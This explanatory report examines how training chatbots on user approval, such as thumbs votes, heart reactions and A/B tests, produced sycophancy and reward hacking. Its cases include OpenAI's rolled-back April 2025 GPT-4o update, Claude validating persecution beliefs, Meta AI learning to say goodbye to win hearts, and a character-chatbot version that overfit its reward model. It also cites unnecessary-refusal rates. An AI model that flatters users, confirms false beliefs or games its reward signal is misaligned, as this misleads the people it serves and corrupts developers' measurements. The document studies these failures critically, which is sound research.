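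In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly, humanlike style and a neutral, machinelike one. The style had no reliable effect on rated quality or on how far the reply swayed people's judgment. If a developer makes a persona sound less warm, users may therefore still reward it for taking their side. Participants also did not seem to recognize flattery, since they described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one.

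### Thumbs-up for conversations that may mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined real votes in a working product rather than experimental ratings on a seven-point scale. The product was Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, which covers conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality and ones in which the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot.

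Severe risk of distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development. Conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs usually escalated as the user looked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it. In some, Claude answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

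Sharma and colleagues had a model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, delegated moral judgments or delegated decisions had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall, and the pattern held across subjects. The paper plots these differences but does not give the numbers.

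The result changes when the transcript shows that harm has already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief during the conversation still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of those who had acted on such a belief went on believing it. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". The classifier partly relied on such regrets to identify these conversations, so low ratings are expected. Even so, the contrast shows that thumbs-down votes can miss harms users haven't noticed, since a user who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to give one.

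These votes don't prove that users preferred the worrying replies. Each vote covered a whole conversation, and the same people might have rated a reply that gently disagreed even higher. Voting was also optional. The share of flagged conversations in the rated data rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not separate changes in Claude from changes in who voted or how much users confided. A company that trains on such votes may be getting them from a different mix of users each month without knowing it.

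A preference in raw votes may not carry over to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the reward model's scores to select among them. Selecting more strictly barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither favored them as strongly as the raw votes would suggest nor did much to prevent them. The automated grader sometimes classified similar replies differently, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

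### Users who object, and users who want the warmth

Average ratings also combine the ratings of people who want opposite things. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users of a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. They estimated that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.46% expressed negative ones. The estimates rely on lists of emotional words, so sarcasm can be misclassified, and people who post on such a forum are not typical users.

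Those who objected often needed an accurate judgment. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and found it supported all of them. Another, who had health anxiety, complained that it made the anxiety worse by providing statistics about illness without question. Those who valued the affirmation included people dealing with trauma, depression or isolation, and several credited it with helping them through a crisis. Some of them would dispute the word "sycophancy". Acknowledging how hard it was to ask for help isn't false praise, and a grader that treated it as such would push the persona toward coldness.

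Votes may also make users look fonder of flattery than they are, because those who object to it can respond without giving a thumbs-down. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less flattering. Some users had trained themselves to skip the compliments, and others had moved to a rival chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot. A user who skips the praise may well upvote the useful answer below it, and one who leaves stops voting. Noshin and colleagues had no voting data to check whether this skews the results.

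### When approval is a misleading signal

The grader in the Meta study also recorded how open each user seemed to disagreement, which gives some help in telling which votes to distrust. For claims that can't be checked from outside, such as an account of the user's own experience, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply in Chatbot Arena was 17.2 points among users who seemed closed to disagreement and 5.3 among users who invited it. When open users made an invalid claim, they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points. Higher stakes did not reliably improve users' judgment. As the possible consequences rose from low to high, the gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but grew from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

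Developers should be most suspicious of a user's approval when the user came for support, described a personal conflict or an unusual belief, and rated the answer before seeing its results. The user is then rating a judgment of their own conduct or ideas, often with only one side of the story available. Approval is better evidence when the user asked for criticism or has already lived with the results of the advice. It is also better evidence on factual questions when the user's claim is valid, but the developer has to know that before relying on the approval.

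How a company collects ratings also affects what they favor. Community Alignment shows that people don't always reward validation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that its annotators were thinking more about values than Arena voters were. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that agreement doesn't dominate where users need correction. An ordinary thumbs-up button does neither, since it collects votes from whoever chooses to press it, on whatever they are discussing.

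None of these studies follows one user's ratings over months. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions to a single interaction, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots comes closer, and enthusiasm faded during it, but it varied how warm the chatbots were, not how much they agreed with users. A person who hears every day that they are right might tire of it, stop noticing it or come to expect it, and each response would produce a different pattern of ratings over time.

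## ChatGPT's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". But on May 2, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering people, the new version had validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Some of this is closer to escalation than to flattery, since a reply can make an angry person angrier without praising them.

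OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the update's effect, but it was a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that a system prompt is easy to change but influences a model less than further training does. On Monday, April 28, engineers began restoring an earlier version.

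OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that it was also sycophantic. Their *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The restored version was a late-March update known internally as GG. Altman complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding, so OpenAI kept GG.

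### OpenAI's diagnosis

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, improved memory and more recent data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before merging them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs votes to the existing reinforcement learning rewards. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor more agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, gave the simpler explanation that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

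Changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. As a hypothetical example, suppose the existing rewards score a flattering reply 0.2 points below a candid one. The thumbs reward raises the flattering reply's score by 0.15 points, and a second change raises it by 0.1. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 points and training starts to favor it, even though the primary reward penalizes flattery as much as before. A sensitive test for flattery could have detected the narrower gap when each change was tested alone, but OpenAI's release process had no such test.

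OpenAI was more careful about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That fits later experiments, in which stored profiles raised over-agreement in some models but not in others.

### How much the votes contributed

The training pooled users' feedback, so people who had never clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down got the new persona too. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from the votes, because the company has not published an ablation, which would compare the model with one retrained without the thumbs reward but otherwise the same way. Even an ablation might not show what share of the change the votes caused. In the example above, removing either change makes the candid reply rank first again, so the whole reversal could be attributed to either one.

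Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, more bluntly than OpenAI, that teams reviewed the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But they also report that the trouble began before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives were receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. GG also dates from March. A reward that OpenAI introduced in the April update can't explain the emails or GG.

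An older form of user feedback may help explain the April 2025 update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that describes "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

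It is unclear whether OpenAI had used votes in training before this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But in its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of its usual ways of teaching models how to behave. The company may have meant that the separate reward was new, but that votes had already influenced training in other ways. It has also not said what the primary reward signal was, or whether people's side-by-side choices were part of it.

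Some of the sycophancy may have come from training that involved no user reactions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, adopted the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After learning to imitate example replies, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more in a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

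Those models learned from prepared datasets rather than live votes, and the researchers did not examine GPT-4o, so the results don't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause. But they make it doubtful that OpenAI could have removed sycophancy just by leaving out the votes. The evidence is consistent with GPT-4o already tending to flatter users and the update strengthening that tendency, with the votes as one likely cause.

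### Why the review missed it

OpenAI checks each candidate model in several ways. It runs offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of messages, and safety tests, which at the time mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also try the model themselves. Finally, OpenAI runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

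The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should act, already listed sycophancy as a behavior to avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

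The update also did well in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out from a handful of finalists because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. That was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs had also served as a reward in training. If users overrate flattery when they vote during training, they will overrate it again in the test. Return rates don't have quite the same flaw, but they also rise when people come back every day for validation.

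OpenAI says some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too quick to prolong conversations and validated users too much. The team even set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal finding, but they give different impressions of how clearly the team had warned the people who approved the release. OpenAI accepts that it released the model because users liked it, and that this was the wrong decision.

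ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. One tested it by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". The A/B test may still have measured users' preferences correctly, because people who post about a chatbot are a small and unusual group, and many others may have gone on enjoying the praise. If so, OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as enough reason to release the update.

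### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and promised to publish the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI has been vaguer about the votes themselves. In its first statement, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" but didn't explain how. It also told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted training so user feedback would not have too much influence. None of these statements commits OpenAI to dropping thumbs as a reward.

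For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training to discourage it. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a separate grader for these measurements. If it used the one from training, the figures could overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader. OpenAI still trains part of GPT-5 on user reactions. Its router, which decides which model answers a message, is trained partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

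Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

In a December memo, details of which the *Journal* obtained, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of LM Arena. According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from the engagement such training produced. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI had written in August that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, but it also said that it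 tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and HH had done well on daily returns.

When OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some protested, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. OpenAI had meanwhile begun offering a choice of personalities, including "candid" and "friendly", which let users change the tone for themselves without giving feedback that changes it for everyone else.

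OpenAI has also broadened its tests, adding sets for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. By August 2026 it was using simulated users to hold long conversations that adapted to the model's replies, and it checked every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the results for ChatGPT's new default models. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of replies from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous model. Live experiments showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate why the results differed. In April 2025 it had also released an update after a favorable live test conflicted with a warning from another check, but this time it had looked specifically for the harm in question in its live experiments.

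The August 2026 report has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's improvement lasted. It does describe a less risky use of user reactions. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged factual errors and asks new models the same kinds of questions. A grader with web access checks the answers, so user approval doesn't determine which ones count as correct.

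## Heart reactions as a training reward at Meta AI

OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4o with and without its thumbs reward, but Meta has published one for heart reactions. In 2025 Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI, varying only the weight of the heart reward, then tested all three on live users. Any differences between the versions should therefore come from the heart reward or from chance.

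### Why Meta chose hearts

Companies usually train reward models on the choices of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues at Meta wanted a signal from the chatbot's users instead. They looked for a reaction that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and associated with longer-term satisfaction. They chose the heart, which users add by holding a finger on a reply and selecting the emoji. Few users do this, but Meta AI has enough traffic to produce many hearts.

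Among new users, hearts were more strongly associated with staying into the second week than thumbs-up were, even after adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. A thumbs-down share ten percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of staying.

Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny. The most successful version raised the share of replies with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. If the retention analysis used the same share, its result implies that this increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The correlation is some evidence that a heart is a sign of satisfaction, but it gives little reason to expect a chatbot trained to collect hearts to keep more users.

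### How the reward model learned to predict hearts

Han and colleagues collected a million replies from Meta AI conversations, of which 100,000 had received a heart. That share is about a hundred times the natural rate, which gave the reward model enough positive examples to learn from. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, learned to estimate the probability p that the reply would get a heart by minimizing

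−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise.

Nobody had compared two replies to the same message, so the reward model had no direct way to learn whether a heart was a response to the reply or to a pleasant conversation that was already ending. The researchers tested part of this problem on a public dataset of paired replies. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest, labeling each reply as accepted or rejected. Its accuracy at picking the better of two replies was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that a developer can train a reward model without pairs, but the researchers discarded replies at random, whereas real hearts depend on the user's mood and on how far the conversation has gone.

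The finished model predicted hearts well. In 5,000 later conversations, it ranked a randomly chosen reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. It also scored the replies that ten earlier chatbot versions, none trained directly on hearts, gave to the same 10,000 messages. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often replies received hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

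The heart reward model was much worse at scoring other qualities. Users sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this, but the filter barely helped, so they left the data largely unchanged and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. They concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

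### Three versions and a live test

All three versions started from Llama 3 70B. The researchers trained them by rejection sampling, with four replies to each message and a KL penalty against the starting model. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Because the researchers added this weight without reducing the others, hearts made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

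They then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
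| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 0.1% of replies receiving a heart to about 0.128%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and less than 1% to 19% for the moderate version.

These intervals are probably too narrow because Han and colleagues assigned whole users to a version but analyzed each message as if it were independent. Messages from one person tend to resemble each other, and someone who likes giving hearts may give many. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. If the true variance were 17% larger than the researchers assumed, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.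 The aggressive version's gain would still be significant if the variance were eight times as large as assumed.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such data determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% to about 2%. The scores fell by 0.07 and 0.25 points, respectively. For a single pair of replies, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. These are the helpfulness model's estimates, since the researchers did not ask people to compare the three versions.

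Safety got slightly worse in both heart-trained versions, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, on a fixed set of test messages. Han and colleagues found that the heart and safety rewards generally conflicted, while hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together. But tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further, and false refusals did not rise. The safety reward may have prevented most of the damage, as the researchers intended, although without margins of error it is hard to tell a small effect from noise.

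### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

As the weight on hearts increased, Meta AI began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version answered each message by saying goodbye again and wishing the user a good rest of the day.

Users often give hearts as they leave, so many of the replies with hearts are farewells. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart, and the reward model learned that association. A user who has just written "thanks, good night" may well give a heart to a warm goodbye, but the heart partly reflects the user's decision to leave, which the chatbot's reply didn't cause. If the reward model also rewards a goodbye when the user has only just arrived, training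 will favor goodbyes at that point too.

Even one round of choosing among four replies can produce a change of this size. Suppose 0.72% of a chatbot's replies contain "bye", and a system generates four replies to each message and always picks one with "bye" if there is one. About 2.8% of the selected replies will then contain it, nearly four times the original share. The match with the aggressive version is probably a coincidence, since the real training ran for about 10,000 steps with several rewards.

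Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Because a cheerful reply that doesn't end with a question looks normal, someone reading individual conversations with the moderate version could easily miss the change, which shows up only across many replies.

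The live test would not have exposed the problem by itself either, because it counted the same reaction that training had rewarded, as OpenAI's A/B tests did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the heart model to approve updates only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

They also suggest changing the training itself. Their setup gave each reward its own set of messages and combined the objectives in a simple weighted mix, so a high heart score could make up for a less useful answer. They propose counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not when the user has just asked something. They did not test this. In Meta's later work on its character chatbots, Nie and colleagues more cautiously decided against using such signals directly in reinforcement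 learning.

### How the persona changed

The goodbyes were the most obvious fault, but they probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Other ways of closing a conversation may have contributed, but most of the increase must have come from something else.

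Han and colleagues attribute it mainly to tone. Replies became more positive and bubbly, with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment-measuring program confirmed the shift. Average length barely changed. When a user expressed thanks, for example, the baseline wished them a wonderful day, while a heart-trained version wished them one "filled with joy, love, and positivity". One reply that the reward model scored highly was "Take care of yourself and know you're loved."

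When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline reply expressed sympathy and ended by asking what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply also offered to talk, but added that tough times are temporary and ended with a list of resources. It was more reassuring and less inquisitive, which some people would welcome and others would take as a polite way of ending the conversation.

Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they were already relatively common. Because the training was pooled, people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet also got the new model.

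This is fairly mild persona drift. Meta wanted more hearts and presumably welcomed some extra warmth, but it didn't intend the chatbot to say goodbye to users who had just started a conversation. The drift also limited one kind of escalation, because conversations that end early have less time to intensify. A reward for continuing the conversation would probably discourage these early goodbyes. Training on approval can therefore make a persona more affectionate without making it try to keep the user talking, and the result depends heavily on which reaction the developer chooses to reward.

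### Did the warmth bring sycophancy?

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. Their sentiment program could detect whether a reply was cheerful, but not whether it endorsed a false belief or took the user's side in a quarrel. They acknowledge that reading examples and measuring sentiment cannot reveal subtler changes, and that the problem is harder because users, rather than researchers, decide which replies get a heart.

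Later experiments give some reason to suspect that such changes occurred. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. One was Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model Meta used. On factual and medical questions, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies did not cause the same decline in accuracy, so the additional training alone doesn't explain it.

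Most of the models still did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before. A safety test like Meta's could therefore miss the change. Meta's lower helpfulness scores might partly reflect it, but those scores combine accuracy with everything else annotators care about. Unlike Meta, Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included validating language in the warmer replies and used no helpfulness reward to discourage errors, so the effect in Meta AI may have been smaller or absent.

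A more recent study, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a change could look like success. The researchers cite Meta's heart experiment and predict many user behaviors instead of one reaction. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. In simulated conversations, they generated several replies at each turn and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. Choosing replies only for the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a blend of 26 signals produced.

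But when Zhu and colleagues chose replies for agreement, appreciation and similar signals, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. They interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company tracking approval, retention and distress would see all three improve. The blend avoided the worst of these effects in simulation, and a model trained with it improved retention in a live test. The comparison with agreement alone used only simulated users, so it shows one way that rewarding approval can fail but not how often real users would respond like this.

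### Sexual content and changes over time

The Meta experiment doesn't show whether the heart reward affected sexual content. It's reasonable to ask, because role-play had one of the largest increases in hearts and the reward model was biased against some valid refusals. But Han and colleagues don't separate romantic or sexual role-play from other kinds, or sexual content from other violations in their safety figures.

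They also counted hearts per message and didn't follow individual users, so the extra hearts may have come from many people giving one each or from a small group giving more than before. Hearts from many people would mean the new tone appealed widely, but if they came from a small group, a few enthusiasts may have outweighed users who found the tone irritating but didn't react. The researchers also don't report whether people in the heart-trained groups came back more often, although they chose hearts partly because of their link with retention.

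Each version went through the heart training only once, so the experiment can't show whether the affection and the goodbyes would keep increasing over repeated rounds. To find out, Meta would have had to repeat the cycle and follow the same people through several versions.

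## Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta's work on its character chatbots went through many rounds of training, unlike the heart experiment. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues developed 15 successive versions of the underlying model, each meant to be more engaging than the last. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta released the other eight afterwards and tested each on live users for seven days.

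Users create characters by writing a name, traits and instructions, and can share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One model generates the replies for every character, so a character's persona depends partly on its creator's instructions and partly on training that all the characters share. Reactions to a flirtatious character could therefore change how a cooking coach behaves. Meta reduced the influence of popular characters by limiting each one to 3% of the conversations it selected for training.

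### From one version to the next

Each round after the launch began with conversations from the model then in use. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and passed a sample to trained annotators, who compared replies to the same message and chose the more engaging one. The annotators also flagged unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta trained the main reward model on their choices.

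Users' own reactions had a smaller role. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, add a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or send written feedback. They mention rerolls as a further signal but don't list them among those they tried. They used only two of the predictions, whether the user would write again and whether they would press thumbs-up, as extra scores when choosing replies by rejection sampling.

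The best-scoring reply to each message entered the training set only if its score passed a threshold. Meta trained the new version to imitate these replies, along with safety examples and data from the original training of Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model. A short stage of direct preference optimization fixed urgent safety and style problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores that the new version's replies received from the reward model. Meta typically gave the result to 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who had the current version. Conversations with the new version then supplied data for the next round.

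This process limited drift in some ways, but how strongly is unknown. The KL penalty used a moving average of the model's own checkpoints as its reference, which restrains movement less than a fixed reference does. But training apparently started from Llama 3.1 70B each time, not from the previous character model, and the Llama 3.1 data stayed in the mix. Nie and colleagues don't give the share of that data, the weight of the penalty or the speed of the moving average, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how far one round could shift the characters.

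Reinforcement learning also improved only the next reply to a fixed conversation. It couldn't directly reward a reply for making the user more attached ten messages later, as training over whole conversations could. The week-long test could still favor a version whose replies had that effect, because it compared everything users did during the week.

### What the live tests measured

Meta judged each version by two measures, which it calls engagement breadth and engagement depth:

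breadth = average over all users of (active days ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

Someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. For depth, the second measure, activity can be the number of messages sent. Depth can rise even if nobody writes more. If 50 people send two messages each and 50 send 20 each, the average is 11. If 25 of the people who send two messages then stop using the characters, the average among those who remain rises to 14. Breadth would fall, so a gain in depth means more when breadth holds steady or also rises.

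The table shows the change in each measure and two reward-model results relevant to why version 12 (V12) failed. A win rate is the share of messages for which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. Meta calculated this rate separately for conversations with the public and for internal ones with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
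|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
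| V15, March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but their detailed results show six, because breadth fell slightly with V8. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved on both by more than the margin of error.

If every change had lasted and built on the one before, the eight releases together would have raised depth by about 74% and breadth by about 21%. Those totals are probably too high, because a week is a short test and much of the initial appeal wore off in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. Some of the gains also came from images rather than the characters' manner. V9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and Nie and colleagues name unprompted images as the main reason for V10's gain. The large increases in depth with V11, V13 and V14 are better evidence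 that training changed the conversations themselves.

Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with older versions. In a live test, the first copy had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Training on the current model's recent conversations with users is therefore commercially useful, which gives a company a reason to keep retraining on new conversations soon after they happen.

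### The V12 failure

V12 was the most successful version Meta had built, judging by the reward model's scores on user traffic. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But on internal traffic they won only 43.7% of the time, and with live users depth fell by 2.9% while breadth stayed flat. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted. Training had pushed it toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably, so high scores no longer meant people would enjoy the conversation.

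They also blame emojis, which they say spiked in V11 and V12 until they changed the annotation guidelines and the training data. But their detailed results show a lower share of replies containing an emoji in V11 (15.9%) and V12 (16.7%) than in V10 (20.2%) or V1 (27.8%). The number of emojis per reply could still have surged, since the share counts a reply with one emoji the same as a reply with ten. Even so, emojis alone are a weak explanation for the failure, because V11 had a similar share and one of the largest gains in depth.

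After V12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at about 60%. A limit is a sensible guard against reward hacking, but there is little evidence for that particular number. V11 exceeded it on user traffic with 66.5%, as did V14 with 68.1%, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but V14 did not. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other release, although a single failure can't establish a reliable threshold for the gap either.

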